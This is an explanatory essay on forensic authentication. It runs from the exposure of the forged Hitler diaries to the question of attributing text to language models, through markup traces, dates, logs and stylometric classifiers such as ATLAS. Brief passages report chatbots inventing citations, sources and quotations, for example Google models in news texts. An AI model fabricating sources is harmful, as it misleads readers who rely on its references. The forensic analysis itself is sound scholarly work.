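Reporters kept the Federal Archives so busy that Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage could not start reading until the weekend of April 30. They worked separately so that neither would influence the other. Henke took the historical background and Oldenhage the factual details.

They first noticed that the writer had never corrected anything. Hitler disliked writing, and they could not imagine that he had kept a diary for over twelve years in the same steady hand without a mistake. The contents were also very thin. When the government issued a law, the diary usually summarized it that day but left out the arguments that had preceded it. The entries on the start of the war contained only what the newspapers had printed. Booms took some volumes home to read and told his wife at midnight that they were so boring it hardly mattered whether they were real.

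These observations were suggestive but limited evidence, because nobody had a genuine Hitler diary to compare with, and a genuine one could also have been dull. Henke himself thought they justified suspicion but did not prove forgery, so the two men began to collect factual errors.

One entry, for January 19, 1934, mentioned a law that the government had never issued. (In Harris's account, the law was real but the diary put it under the wrong year.) Another, for June 22, 1934, called Franz Gürtner the "Reich and Prussian Minister of Justice", a title not in official use until October 16. The entry for January 9, 1934, described Hitler trying to stop President Hindenburg from sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, whom the Nazis blamed for the Reichstag fire. But the records of Hitler's chancellery showed that Hindenburg had turned down the Dutch plea for mercy three days earlier.

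The title is only modest evidence of a later date, like the word "stampeding" in the Beale papers. The entry on van der Lubbe is harder to reconcile with a genuine diary because it describes a conversation that would have had no purpose.

Stern could have found such errors itself. In 1981 Heidemann read three entries about Hitler's visits to the old regiment of Wilhelm Mohnke, a former SS general, to Mohnke himself. Mohnke told him that the troops had not been in one of the barracks on that date, that the regiment received the name used in the diary only later, and that as far as he knew Hitler had never visited the other barracks. Heidemann suggested that Hitler had written down what he planned to do. That kind of explanation can account for almost any false entry, but it also makes the diary useless as a record of what happened.

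Some officials at the Interior Ministry did not accept the first textual findings as sufficient either. Henke does not give their reasons, though a real diarist can misremember a date or a title. The archives asked Stern for more volumes, and a courier brought four from the Swiss bank. Within hours, Henke and Oldenhage had found where the forger got his information.

### Why shared errors are evidence of copying

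Kujau's main source was Max Domarus's 1962 edition of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, which follows Hitler almost day by day from 1932 to 1945. He also used the Nazi Party's newspaper, the Völkischer Beobachter. The diaries covered the same events as Domarus and often quoted him directly. Booms noticed that they had no entries for days on which Domarus had nothing. Domarus's book starts in 1932, which also explains why the diaries became continuous in that year, the pattern that had worried Trevor-Roper at the opera.

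The diary also repeated mistakes from its sources. Time gives the example of a rally in Breslau. Domarus and the diary both put the crowd at half a million, while more reliable reports had estimated 130,000.

Two accounts may agree on something true because both describe the same event, but a shared mistake suggests that they are not independent, since there are many ways to be wrong and two writers working separately are unlikely to make the same error. Teachers reason this way when two students sitting together give the same strange answer.

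We can put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose that an independent diarist would get the size of a crowd right 80% of the time, and that a tenth of the wrong guesses would be "half a million". Suppose also that a copyist repeats whatever the source says 90% of the time. If the source is correct, finding the same figure in the diary gives a likelihood ratio for copying of 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If the source has the wrong figure of half a million, the ratio is

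0.9 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 45

Three unrelated errors of this kind would give 45 × 45 × 45, or about 91,000.

However, this shows only that the two texts are connected. Domarus relied heavily on the Völkischer Beobachter, and Hitler could have taken an inflated crowd figure from the same newspaper, or believed it because he liked it. A genuine diary might therefore contain the same error. The strongest evidence of forgery comes from mistakes that first appeared in Domarus's book, since it was published seventeen years after Hitler died, and from mistakes about matters that Hitler knew at first hand.

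The best-known error is of the second type. In August 1937 Hitler sent a telegram congratulating General Franz Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. In the diary, von Epp congratulates Hitler on that anniversary instead, which is impossible because Hitler was only 48.

Accounts disagree about whose mistake this was. Time and Harris both report that Domarus reversed the telegram and Kujau copied him. Henke, who had checked the diary against the book, writes that Domarus quotes the telegram correctly and Kujau misunderstood it. If Henke is right, as seems likely, the most famous example of a shared error was Kujau's error alone. The mistake still shows that Hitler did not write the entry, because he would have known which of the two men had served for fifty years.

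Henke admitted that the task "was not very difficult" and thought any historian who knew recent German history could have exposed the diaries. Stern employed such historians, but its reporters and managers had kept them out of the project. Norman Stone, a biographer of Hitler who could read the old script, also decided quickly that the volumes in London were fakes. He compared the diary's breathless entry for the day Hitler took power to a "Charlie Chaplin" version of Hitler.

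### Rendell and the capital letters

While the archivists were reading, Peter Koch, one of Stern's editors, was defending the diaries on American television. He had brought the 1932 and 1945 volumes with him, and on May 4 Rendell met him at a studio in Manhattan. Rendell had prepared to examine the diaries for Newsweek before its deal with Stern collapsed, and he had about a hundred samples of Hitler's genuine writing.

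According to Harris, Rendell thought at once that "everything looked wrong". The ink looked modern, nobody had blotted the pages, and the signatures were poor. But under a microscope he saw no tracing or other obvious technical fault.

Rendell then had Stern's staff photocopy 22 pages of the 1932 volume. He and an assistant cut out the capital letters and pasted them up in groups, so that they could compare every E in the diary with every E in the genuine samples. A good overall likeness was then less likely to hide differences in individual letters. By early afternoon on May 5, he could show Koch clear mismatches in E, H and K.

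Koch asked how three other experts could have missed this. Rendell pointed out that most of the comparison samples in their reports had come from Stern and Heidemann, which was true of Hilton's report. In Hamburg, the head of Stern's publishing house was unimpressed because Rendell had spent only a few hours on the diaries, while the earlier examiners had taken weeks. But the extra time hadn't helped them, because their comparison samples included forgeries.

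Other judgments of the handwriting were less systematic. The autograph dealer Charles Hamilton, who had seen photocopies of a few excerpts, told Time that the writing was too smooth and that its lines didn't fall at the end, as Hitler's tended to. David Irving, a British writer later notorious for denying the Holocaust, saw a volume for April 1945 in which the lines did slope downward. He had been calling the diaries fakes but now declared them genuine, partly because the slope fitted a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease by Hitler's doctor. Rendell later identified the slanting lines as the only basic feature of Hitler's handwriting that Kujau had imitated.

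By May 6 the materials, the contents and the handwriting all pointed to forgery. This agreement was much stronger evidence than that of the three reports in 1982, because no single mistake could explain it. A bad comparison sample might have misled Rendell, but it could not explain the polyester in the binding or Domarus's errors in the text. Kujau confessed on May 26, and police found blank notebooks of the same kind at his house. He and Heidemann both went to prison.

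### The full text, forty years later

Stern kept most of the diaries in its archives until 2023, when the broadcaster NDR put the full text online. The political scientist Hajo Funke and the historian Heike Görtemaker examined it for NDR and found that Kujau had written Holocaust denial into the diaries. In the forged entries, Hitler does not know that Europe's Jews are being murdered, and he is looking for somewhere in the East for them to live.

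GHWK Berlin's *Kujau's Hitler and the Wannsee Conference* (2023), an article from the memorial at the villa where Nazi officials met in January 1942 to coordinate the genocide, compares the diary with the minutes of that meeting. Kujau's entry for January 28 follows the minutes closely. The minutes put the number of Jews in Europe at over 11 million, and the diary puts it at "over 10 million". In both, a state secretary named Bühler makes the same complaints about epidemics and illicit trading. The minutes also describe forced labor in which most people would die, and a plan to deal with the survivors. Kujau kept much of the wording but changed it to leave out the murder.

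Copying is harder to detect here than in the Breslau entry because Kujau altered figures and reassigned remarks. The evidence of copying is the run of matching phrases, which two writers would not produce by chance. The matches alone do not prove forgery, since Hitler himself could have seen the minutes.

This passage also contradicts Henke, who wrote that the diaries did not mention secret affairs known only from later archival research. The Wannsee meeting was secret, and historians know what was discussed from minutes found after the war. Henke's verdict on the volumes he had read was right, but he had read only a few of the sixty-odd, and his description did not hold for the rest.

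The text also changes the usual picture of Kujau as a cheerful swindler who only wanted money. According to GHWK Berlin, he repeatedly called himself a neo-Nazi, and Lothar Zaulich, the press spokesman of a neo-Nazi group, helped him write the diaries. If so, Kujau wrote out every page by hand but had a co-author whom no handwriting examination could have revealed. Michael Hollmann, the president of the Federal Archives, told Dawn (2023) that the diaries were an attempt to give Nazi crimes "a human veneer". In 1983 the laboratories and archivists only needed to establish that Hitler did not write them, and nobody looked closely at what the forger wanted readers to believe.

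## Which paper-and-ink tests have no counterpart in a model's text?

A disputed paragraph from a chatbot may reach an examiner as an email, a screenshot or a printout. The examiner can test the printout's paper and toner, but the results apply only to the printout. A string of characters has none of the thread, gauze, board or paper that chemists examined in the Hitler diaries.

The parts for the supposed Schubert symphony show how much physical tests can reveal. The paper's fibers and sizing gave no reason to doubt the claimed date, but Werthmann reports that the paper of all twelve bundles glowed under ultraviolet light. The correction fluid contained a crystal form of titanium dioxide that chemists first made in 1941. Toner on the photocopied pages had a pattern typical of dry powder fixed by heat, and the first German copier of this type was installed in a Düsseldorf bank in 1961. Strokes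 touched up in ink let infrared light through, while the other strokes absorbed it.

If someone typed every note of those parts into a music program and printed them out, an orchestra could play the same symphony from the new sheets, but the sheets would have none of this evidence.

### The tests one by one

| Test | What it can show on paper | What remains in a string of characters | Nearest substitute |
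|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the paper | An ingredient is too recent for the claimed date | Nothing | The date of the model's training, and the facts that the text mentions |
| Formula of the ink | The ink went on sale after the claimed date | Nothing | Wording typical of one generation of chatbots |
| Aging of the ink | How long the writing has been on the page | Nothing | A dated copy that somebody else has kept |
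| Indentations | What someone wrote on the sheet above | Nothing, apart from references to earlier messages | The rest of the conversation |
| Erasures and corrections | An earlier reading under the present one | Nothing | A saved history of versions |
| Binding | Whether the pages belong together, and when someone bound them | Nothing | The order of messages in the service's records |
| Original or copy | Whether a pen, a press or a copier made the marks | Nothing | None, since exact copies do not differ |

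Indentations come closest to having a counterpart. A pen presses through to the sheets below, and examiners can make the grooves visible with an electrostatic charge and toner. If page 4 of a witness statement has the impression of a page 3 that differs from the one in the file, somebody has probably replaced page 3. A chatbot's reply also depends on the messages before it. A reply that begins "Yes, the second option is cheaper" shows that an earlier message contained at least two options. But an examiner cannot recover the wording of that message from the reply, whereas an electrostatic test can sometimes recover what was written on a missing sheet.

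Tests for erasure have no counterpart in a model's text. On paper, scraping or bleaching a word damages the fibers, and ultraviolet or infrared light often shows where a second ink covers the first. A model normally adds tokens in order without revising earlier ones, so its text has no earlier draft beneath it. If the customer in the refund dispute changes "may be eligible" to "are eligible" in a copy of the bank's reply, the altered text has no gap, stain or second ink. The new wording may be a little less probable under the model, but many unedited replies also contain a few improbable words.

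One advantage of having no original is that every examiner can have a perfect copy of the text and run as many tests as they like without damaging it. Hilton and the Rhineland-Palatinate police both had to work partly from photocopies, which lose pen pressure and ink color, and BAM had only tiny samples.

### Goodman's distinction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general account of this difference in *Languages of Art* (1968). He called a work of art autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* gives the example of Raphael's *Madonna del Granduca*. Only the canvas Raphael painted in 1505 is that work, however good a copy is. Etching is autographic too, because a Rembrandt etching can have many genuine prints, but each has to come from the plate Rembrandt used.

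Goodman called literature and music allographic. On his view, a novel is its text, and any copy with the same spelling and punctuation is genuine, no matter who made it or when.

A text can be copied exactly because writing uses a limited set of characters, and small differences in the shape of a letter do not change which letter it is. Someone who copies a message of 1,000 characters has finished once all 1,000 match, and a better instrument would not reveal any further difference in the text. In a painting, according to Goodman's theory, any difference in a mark may matter, however small, so a copyist can never be sure of having matched every relevant feature. Goodman pointed out that even if nobody can now tell two pictures apart, people who know that one is a copy can learn to see differences they missed before.

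Goodman applied this to a story by Jorge Luis Borges about Pierre Menard, a fictional French author who tries to write a novel that is word for word identical to *Don Quixote*. Goodman held that Menard had only produced another copy of Cervantes's text. Other philosophers would include context in the definition of a work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such view, which Jerrold Levinson explored for music, on which identical texts from different settings can be different works. On either view, the two texts have the same sequence of characters, so an examiner who has a page without its history cannot tell which text it came from.

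The claim that a text came from model X is a claim about its history, like the claim that Raphael painted a certain canvas. But two texts with different histories can be identical. If a person retypes a chatbot's reply exactly, an examiner can't distinguish the copy from the original by its characters.

Anyone can copy the words of a will as easily as those of a poem, but courts still care very much who signed it. Goodman's conclusion that authenticity matters only for works without notation may be right for art, but it is wrong for wills and refund promises. Goodman also accepted that a person could pass off a new composition as Haydn's, even though nobody could forge a copy of a symphony that Haydn really wrote. In the Schubert case, BAM showed that the sheets were modern, but someone could have copied an old symphony onto them. Whether Schubert composed the music was a question for musicologists,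 who had their own doubts.

### Can the wording rule out a model?

Groundwood refuted the violin label, but ordinary sampling leaves no word that could refute a model in the same way. The reason lies in how the software turns the model's score z_i for each token i into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every token has a probability above zero, though a computer may round an extremely small one down to zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero.

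Many services change this by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the earlier example, "Cremona", "Italy" and "the" had 80% between them, so with p set to 0.8, only those three remain and the model can't produce "The violin was made in Saxony". Some software goes further and always takes the most probable token, so each prompt can have only one answer.

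A cutoff can make wording into strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person writes a passage of 200 tokens and that each token has a 2% chance of being one that model X's software would have cut off. If these chances are independent, the probability that the whole passage stays within the limits is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

A text that model X wrote never contains a forbidden token. A passage without one therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.018, or 56, in favor of the model, while a single forbidden token reduces the ratio to zero.

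To apply this test, however, the examiner has to know the weights, the cutoff and everything the model had in front of it, most importantly the prompt. If a user told the model to copy out a sentence about Saxony, that instruction made "Saxony" the most probable next word. The test would therefore show only that the model could not have written the text in answer to one particular prompt, and the parties may disagree about what the prompt was. A later edit can also add a forbidden token to a text that the model did write.

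Developers may create similar exclusions for stylistic reasons. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide in which volunteer editors collect clues to chatbot text, reports that since September 2026 more and more new models seem to be hard-coded never to use an em dash. If a developer has set the em dash's probability to zero, finding one in an unedited text would exclude the model as the source. But the editors judge only from outputs, and a model that uses an em dash once in 100,000 words would look the same to them.

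Length can also exclude a source. The guide's editors recall that ChatGPT used to stop partway through a long reply until the user selected "continue generating." An unbroken reply well past the length at which it stopped could not have come from ChatGPT at that time.

### Leftover markup and hidden characters

The nearest thing to a fiber or a pigment in a model's text is code not meant for the reader. When a chatbot cites a web page, its software inserts a code that the chat window displays as a link. If a user copies the reply and pastes it elsewhere, the raw code may be copied too.

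Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing lists several such codes. Text from ChatGPT may contain "turn0search0", with the last number rising through the text, or a string that includes "oaicite". Text from Grok, xAI's chatbot, sometimes has a tag containing "grok-card" after a citation. Bracketed labels such as "[web:1]" have appeared since the fall of 2025 and may be specific to the search service Perplexity. Some users also paste text that names the chatbot. In June 2026, a Wikipedia editor submitted an edit summary that began with "Claude responded:".

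These codes come from the product around the model, not from the model's weights, so they can identify ChatGPT without showing which version wrote the text. The same model in another company's app may leave no code. Formatting can also come from the product. In November 2024, the system prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 included an instruction to indent nested bullet points by two spaces and nested items in numbered lists by three. This spacing in a text may result from that prompt, but many programmers indent their lists the same way.

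Some codes also give a rough earliest date for a text. Wikipedia's editors first saw "turn0search0" in February 2025, so the code would be suspicious in a text supposedly written in 2023. As with "stampeding" in the Beale papers, the first known appearance may not be the first use.

Web links can carry a similar trace. ChatGPT may add the label "utm_source=openai" to the address of a page it cites, and Microsoft Copilot and Grok have their own labels. The guide's editors once wrote that ChatGPT's label "definitively" proved its involvement, but by October 2026 they had softened this to "near-definitively", because Google has occasionally listed addresses that already contained the label. They also warn that the label does not show who wrote the surrounding text, since a person may have used ChatGPT only to find a source.

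Other traces can be invisible on the screen. In ChatGPT's output, Unicode private-use characters, which have no standard symbols, may surround the "turn0search0" code. Curly and straight quotation marks are also different characters, although some fonts make the two kinds of apostrophe look the same. ChatGPT and DeepSeek typically produce curly marks, while Gemini and Claude typically produce straight ones. This is a weak class characteristic, because Microsoft Word and Apple's devices turn straight marks into curly ones as people type.

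All of these traces disappear when somebody retypes the text, and most disappear in a screenshot. Anyone can also add them in seconds, typing a dozen characters to make a text look as if it came from ChatGPT, whereas Kujau had to fill whole notebooks by hand.

The value of such a code therefore depends on who might have wanted to add it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 500 texts pasted from ChatGPT contains a leftover code, and that only 1 in a million essays by unaided students does, since students have no reason to incriminate themselves. A code in a student's essay then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.002 / 0.000001, or 2,000, in favor of ChatGPT. Now suppose that 1 in 10 people who want to blame ChatGPT for an offensive paragraph would type in a code to make the story convincing. The ratio is then 0.002 / 0.1, or 0.02, which makes the same code evidence that the paragraph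 is a fake.

### What dates can still show

A text cannot be older than the model that wrote it, just as a label cannot be older than the materials it is made from. An examiner could find the groundwood in the label itself, but has to learn a text's date from a source outside the text.

Passages on Wikipedia are easy to date because the site stores every version of every article with the time of the edit, and its editors have tools to find the version in which a passage first appeared. According to Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing", editors can safely rule out AI use in an edit made before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The editors acknowledge that OpenAI already had similarly powerful models, but these were paid services that few people knew about. The rule is therefore very reliable for ordinary edits and slightly less so for edits by people who worked with language models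 at the time. In a dispute over one particular model, the relevant date is the end of its training rather than its release, because employees and outside testers use a model before the public can.

A text can also contain facts too recent for a model to have learned. A model learns from training data collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a text describes an event after model X's cutoff, that counts against model X, though how much depends on how easily the model could have guessed it. A model guessing the winner of a later election between two candidates will be right about half the time, but it has almost no chance of guessing the exact number of votes.

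This test was stronger a few years ago. Chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often could not look anything up, and their output included disclaimers such as "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022", which a user pasted into an article about an Illinois mental hospital in November 2023. Wikipedia's editors now list these disclaimers as historical. Most current chatbots can search the web, and a user can always paste a news story into the prompt. The text sometimes shows that the model was given outside material. An article about a Czech mountain, edited in March 2025, described information as limited "in the provided search results", so the cutoff of the model that wrote it is weak evidence of what the model could have known.

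Out-of-date knowledge can also be a clue. Chatbots writing for Wikipedia sometimes use formatting templates that editors deleted after the model's knowledge cutoff, or categories that have since been renamed. Some older chatbots also wrote citations with supposed access dates about a year before the edit. But a person returning to Wikipedia after a long break might also use old templates or category names, and a person who copied an old citation might copy its access date too.

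Some anachronisms reveal an invention without identifying its source. In one example from the guide, ChatGPT cited a 1967 article by the engineer Charles LeGeyt Fortescue, who had died more than thirty years earlier. The date is similar to the 1834 watermark in the supposed Byron manuscript. It shows that the reference is false, but not that ChatGPT produced it, because many models and some people invent references.

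Wording can suggest when a text was written, as an ink's formula can. Wikipedia's editors associate "delve" with chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. They also report that chatbots almost never warned readers to treat a claim as one thing "rather than" another before about July 2026. Both clues are less reliable than an ink's sale date, because people used these words long before chatbots did and still can.

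### Metadata and the archivists

A word processor usually stores metadata with a file, such as its creation time, the user's name and how long the file was open. If the metadata show that 3,000 words appeared in a student's file within a minute of its creation, the student probably pasted them in. But the metadata belong to the file, so the same text in a new file gets new metadata. The dates also come from the computer's clock, which its owner can change. And the pasted text may have come from the student's own notes.

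Archivists faced this problem long before chatbots, when offices began keeping records on computers. Their methods come from diplomatics, the study of how documents are made and what form they take. The French monk Jean Mabillon founded it in 1681 with a treatise on telling genuine medieval charters from false ones. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted diplomatics to digital records. Since the late 1990s, she has directed InterPARES, an international research project on keeping such records authentic.

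Duranti and her colleagues divide authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the facts that distinguish it from other records, including who made it, who received it, when, and in the course of what business. The record has integrity if its content is complete and unaltered in every essential respect. Neither implies that the content is true, so an authentic transcript of a chatbot's reply can be full of mistakes.

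An archivist can seldom establish a record's identity or integrity by inspecting the file alone. Archivists following InterPARES therefore ask how people created and kept the record: who had permission to change it, what procedures guarded against loss and tampering, and whether the organization relied on it in its ordinary work. If the answers are satisfactory, they presume that the record is authentic until they have a reason to doubt it.

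The project also concluded that an archive can preserve only the ability to reproduce a digital record, not the record itself as an object, as it would a charter. Each time someone opens the record, a computer assembles it from stored data. After a few decades the archive may have converted those data to a new format, so the sequence of bits can change completely while the record remains authentic.

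A paragraph copied from a chatbot has lost nearly everything these archivists would ask about. It has no sender, recipient or date, and it is separated from the messages around it. Henke had the same problem with Stern's scattered sheets in 1982, but he could send them to a laboratory.

### Are servers and logs the missing paper?

Someone might object that a model's text has a physical basis. Chips in a data center produced it, using electricity and giving off heat, and the service probably logged it. On this view, the hardware and logs are the counterparts of paper and ink, and examiners have been wrong to look for those counterparts in the text.

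The hardware is little help in identifying where a text came from. A chip in a data center works on many users' requests and reuses its memory, so it keeps no lasting mark of any one reply. It can slightly affect the wording, since different chips and workloads round numbers differently, and a tiny difference may decide which of two almost equally probable tokens comes next. But another machine could also have produced the same word, and an examiner would have to run the model again to see the effect.

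Logs can be much better evidence than style. In the refund dispute, style gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, but a log entry containing the promise, under the customer's account and dated March 3, would nearly settle the matter. Unlike paper, though, a log is separate from the text. Stern could not give the laboratories Kujau's writing without also giving them the whitener in the page. The customer can hand over the bank's reply without the log, which stays with the bank or its supplier. If the bank deletes or alters the entry, the customer's copy stays the same.

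A log is itself a digital record, so its identity and integrity can also be questioned, especially when one side in the dispute controls it. It is a form of provenance, like a dealer's sales ledger. A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer may have no log, or may write a false one afterward. A missing entry is evidence against the model's authorship only if the log is complete. If a provider deletes conversations after thirty days and the dispute begins a year later, an empty search result is equally likely whether or not the model wrote the text.

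## Can writing style show which model wrote a text?

If there is no log, or only one side in the dispute controls it, an examiner may have only the wording to go on. Scholars have long identified human authors by measuring features of their writing, a method called stylometry. The best-known case is the Federalist papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to support the US Constitution. Twelve of them might have been by either Hamilton or Madison. *Inference and Disputed Authorship: The Federalist* (1964), by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, used counts of common words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which writers use on any subject and choose without much thought. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace combined many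 such differences into odds, which strongly favored Madison for all twelve essays.

Their problem was easier than most disputes about models because they had only two candidates, and both men had left plenty of other writing on similar subjects. A text from a chatbot may have come from any of dozens of models, and developers release new versions every few months.

### Training a classifier

The most direct method is to collect texts from each candidate model, label them with their source, and train a program to predict the label. Sun and colleagues did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) using an embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a long list of numbers. A final layer converts those numbers into one score for each candidate, and training adjusts the network until the true source usually scores highest.

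In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this method on texts from five families of models. It identified the right family for 99.6% of texts like those in its training data, but for only 72.0% of texts from later versions of the same families.

One likely reason is that a classifier learns whatever separates its training texts, including accidental differences. In this collection, for example, Claude's texts averaged 199 words and Mistral's 162. A classifier that relied on length would do well until a new version of Mistral wrote longer answers, or a user asked Claude for 150 words.

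### How ATLAS compares the candidates

Ko and colleagues designed their method, ATLAS, to depend less on such shortcuts. It learns to predict each family's text separately, without being trained to choose between families. It then attributes a questioned document to the family whose predictions fit the document best.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, and left those weights unchanged. They added new weights for each family, plus some that all the families share. Together these additions come to only 0.33% of the model. They trained the additions on about 30,000 texts from each family, solely to raise the probability of each next token. The result is in effect five copies of Qwen, each adapted to one family's writing, such as GPT's or Claude's.

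To test a document, ATLAS runs all five copies over it and records the probability each copy gives to every token. This resembles the rule Pang and colleagues describe, which picks the candidate that makes the text most probable. But the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, so ATLAS uses the adapted copies in place of those models.

The simplest way to finish would be to multiply each copy's probabilities and choose the largest product. The trouble is that one unusual token can then outweigh all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has twenty tokens and that we compare only the GPT and Claude copies. On nineteen of the tokens, the Claude copy gives a probability 1.2 times as high as the GPT copy does. The last token is part of a rare product name, and there the GPT copy's probability is 1,000 times as high. The product favors GPT by

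1,000 / 1.2^19 ≈ 31

even though nearly every token points to Claude. The product name may have appeared in a few of the GPT training texts by chance.

ATLAS therefore limits, or clips, what any one token can contribute. The score of family k at token t is

r_k,t = Π_(j≠k) min(p_k,t / p_j,t, 1)^(1/T)

where p_k,t is the probability that family k's copy gave to the token, and the product runs over all the other families j. A family scores 1 on a token if no other copy gave it a higher probability, and otherwise scores somewhere between 0 and 1. The number T sets how sharply the score falls. ATLAS averages the scores over all the tokens and over four values of T (1, 2, 4 and 8), then picks the family with the highest average.

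In the example, when T is 1, Claude scores 1 on nineteen tokens and 0.001 on the last, an average of 0.95. GPT scores 0.83 on nineteen tokens and 1 on the last, an average of 0.84. Averaging over all four values of T gives 0.96 for Claude and 0.92 for GPT, so ATLAS attributes the text to Claude. The product name can lower Claude's average by at most one token's share.

Clipping helps because the copies are rough imitations of the real models, and their errors matter most when the real model has changed. In a comparison with 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8% and changed accuracy on familiar versions by less than one percentage point. Clipping also discards genuine evidence, so it would be a mistake if the copies reproduced the real models exactly.

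A clipped score is also not a likelihood ratio, so an examiner cannot put 0.96 or 0.92 into the formula for updating odds. The examiner has to measure how often ATLAS is right and wrong on texts of known origin.

### What happens when the models change

Ko and colleagues built a collection of texts called MAABench. They gave the same headline, title or product description to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and asked for 90 to 220 words of prose with no headings or lists. Each of these five "families" is broader than a line such as Claude Opus, so the test is whether a text can be traced to its developer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

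The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, all from one version of each family. The researchers then changed the kind of text, the version, or both:

| Test | Sun and colleagues' classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New domains (patents and forum questions) | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
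| New domains and new versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

In the new domains, the prompt also told each model to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online forum, so ATLAS reached 98.0% despite a modest change of instructions as well as of subject. Its accuracy fell far more on new versions of the models, and the drop was generally larger for newer versions.

ATLAS attributed most of the texts it misclassified to Claude. It attributed 32.5% of texts from new versions of Gemini to Claude, and 52.5% when the domain was also new. For new versions of GPT, the figures were 13.7% and 24.2%. It recognized more than 92% of Claude's own texts in both tests.

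The choice of training versions may explain part of this. The GPT and Gemini training texts came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, but the Claude texts came from Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If 2026 models share stylistic traits that earlier models lacked, ATLAS would have learned to attribute some of those traits to Claude. Claude's style also had less time to change, since its three test versions all came out within six months of Opus 4.6.

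These error rates show how much more likely ATLAS is to answer "Claude" if Claude wrote the text than if Gemini did. On familiar data, ATLAS got at least 97% of every family's texts right, so this likelihood ratio is at least 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. With new versions it is roughly 0.92 / 0.325, or about 3. With new versions and new domains it falls below 2. An examiner who quoted the 99.7% figure in a dispute over a newly released model would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

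### Naming the source without a list

An examiner can also ask a language model who wrote the text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this with texts by 34 models from 11 labs, released between September 2024 and October 2026. The models wrote stories from 25 prompts, news articles on 25 recent topics, and opinion pieces from 25 briefs. Five models, some of them among the 34, acted as detectors. Each detector saw one text at a time, with no web access, sample texts or list of candidates, and had to name the developer, model family and version.

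| Detector | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right lab: texts from the other eight labs | Right family: all texts | Right version: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

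Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from the three big labs, which is remarkable for a test without candidates. But an examiner needs to know how often the answer "Anthropic", "OpenAI" or "Google" is correct, and that also depends on how often the detector gives those answers for texts from anyone else.

In this collection, about 38 of every 100 texts came from the three big labs and 62 from the other eight. Fable 5.2 got nearly all of the 38 right and about 40 of the 62 wrong. If all 40 wrong answers named one of the big three, an answer naming one of them would be correct only about half the time. Such an answer would be correct far more often for texts that people paste into emails and essays, if most of those come from the big three. The two weakest detectors show the same problem in an extreme form, since they mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" whatever the text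 was, which gets some answers right without skill.

Identifying the exact version of a model is much harder than identifying the lab that made it. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. This kind of detector learns a model's style from its own training data, which can have included hardly any text from a new model. Similarly, the examiner who compared the ink on the Schubert parts with ninety other inks could not have identified an ink missing from that collection.

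The lab's style seems to last longer. Opus 5.5 recognized the lab behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, though both came out after it. ATLAS did worse on new versions, but it had learned from only one version of each family and worked with texts much shorter than a full story, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

A classifier trained on labeled samples of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might tell the two apart better than a detector relying on memory, but neither study tested this. For now, the evidence for attributing a text to a Claude model is much stronger than the evidence for attributing it to Claude Opus 5.5 specifically.

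### What each lab's writing looks like

The detectors also had to list the features behind each answer, with quotations. Desai and colleagues grouped these explanations and looked for traits that the detectors noted much more often for one lab than for any other. The three strongest detectors largely agreed:

| Lab | Content and tone | Form and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list, one-line paragraphs in stories |
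| Anthropic | Charitable treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes, clauses joined by repeated "and" in stories |
| Google | Piled-up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, invented sources and quotations in news | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, datelines in news |

These traits are tendencies. To count as typical of a lab, a trait had to appear in a detector's explanations for at least 25% of the lab's texts in one genre. That rate also had to be at least 15 percentage points higher than any other lab's, and at least 1.5 times as high. A trait noted in 45% of one lab's texts and 30% of another's would just qualify, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Several traits together are stronger evidence, but not as strong as multiplying their ratios would suggest, because some traits tend to occur together. For example, a writer who hedges every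 claim will probably also point out gaps in the evidence.

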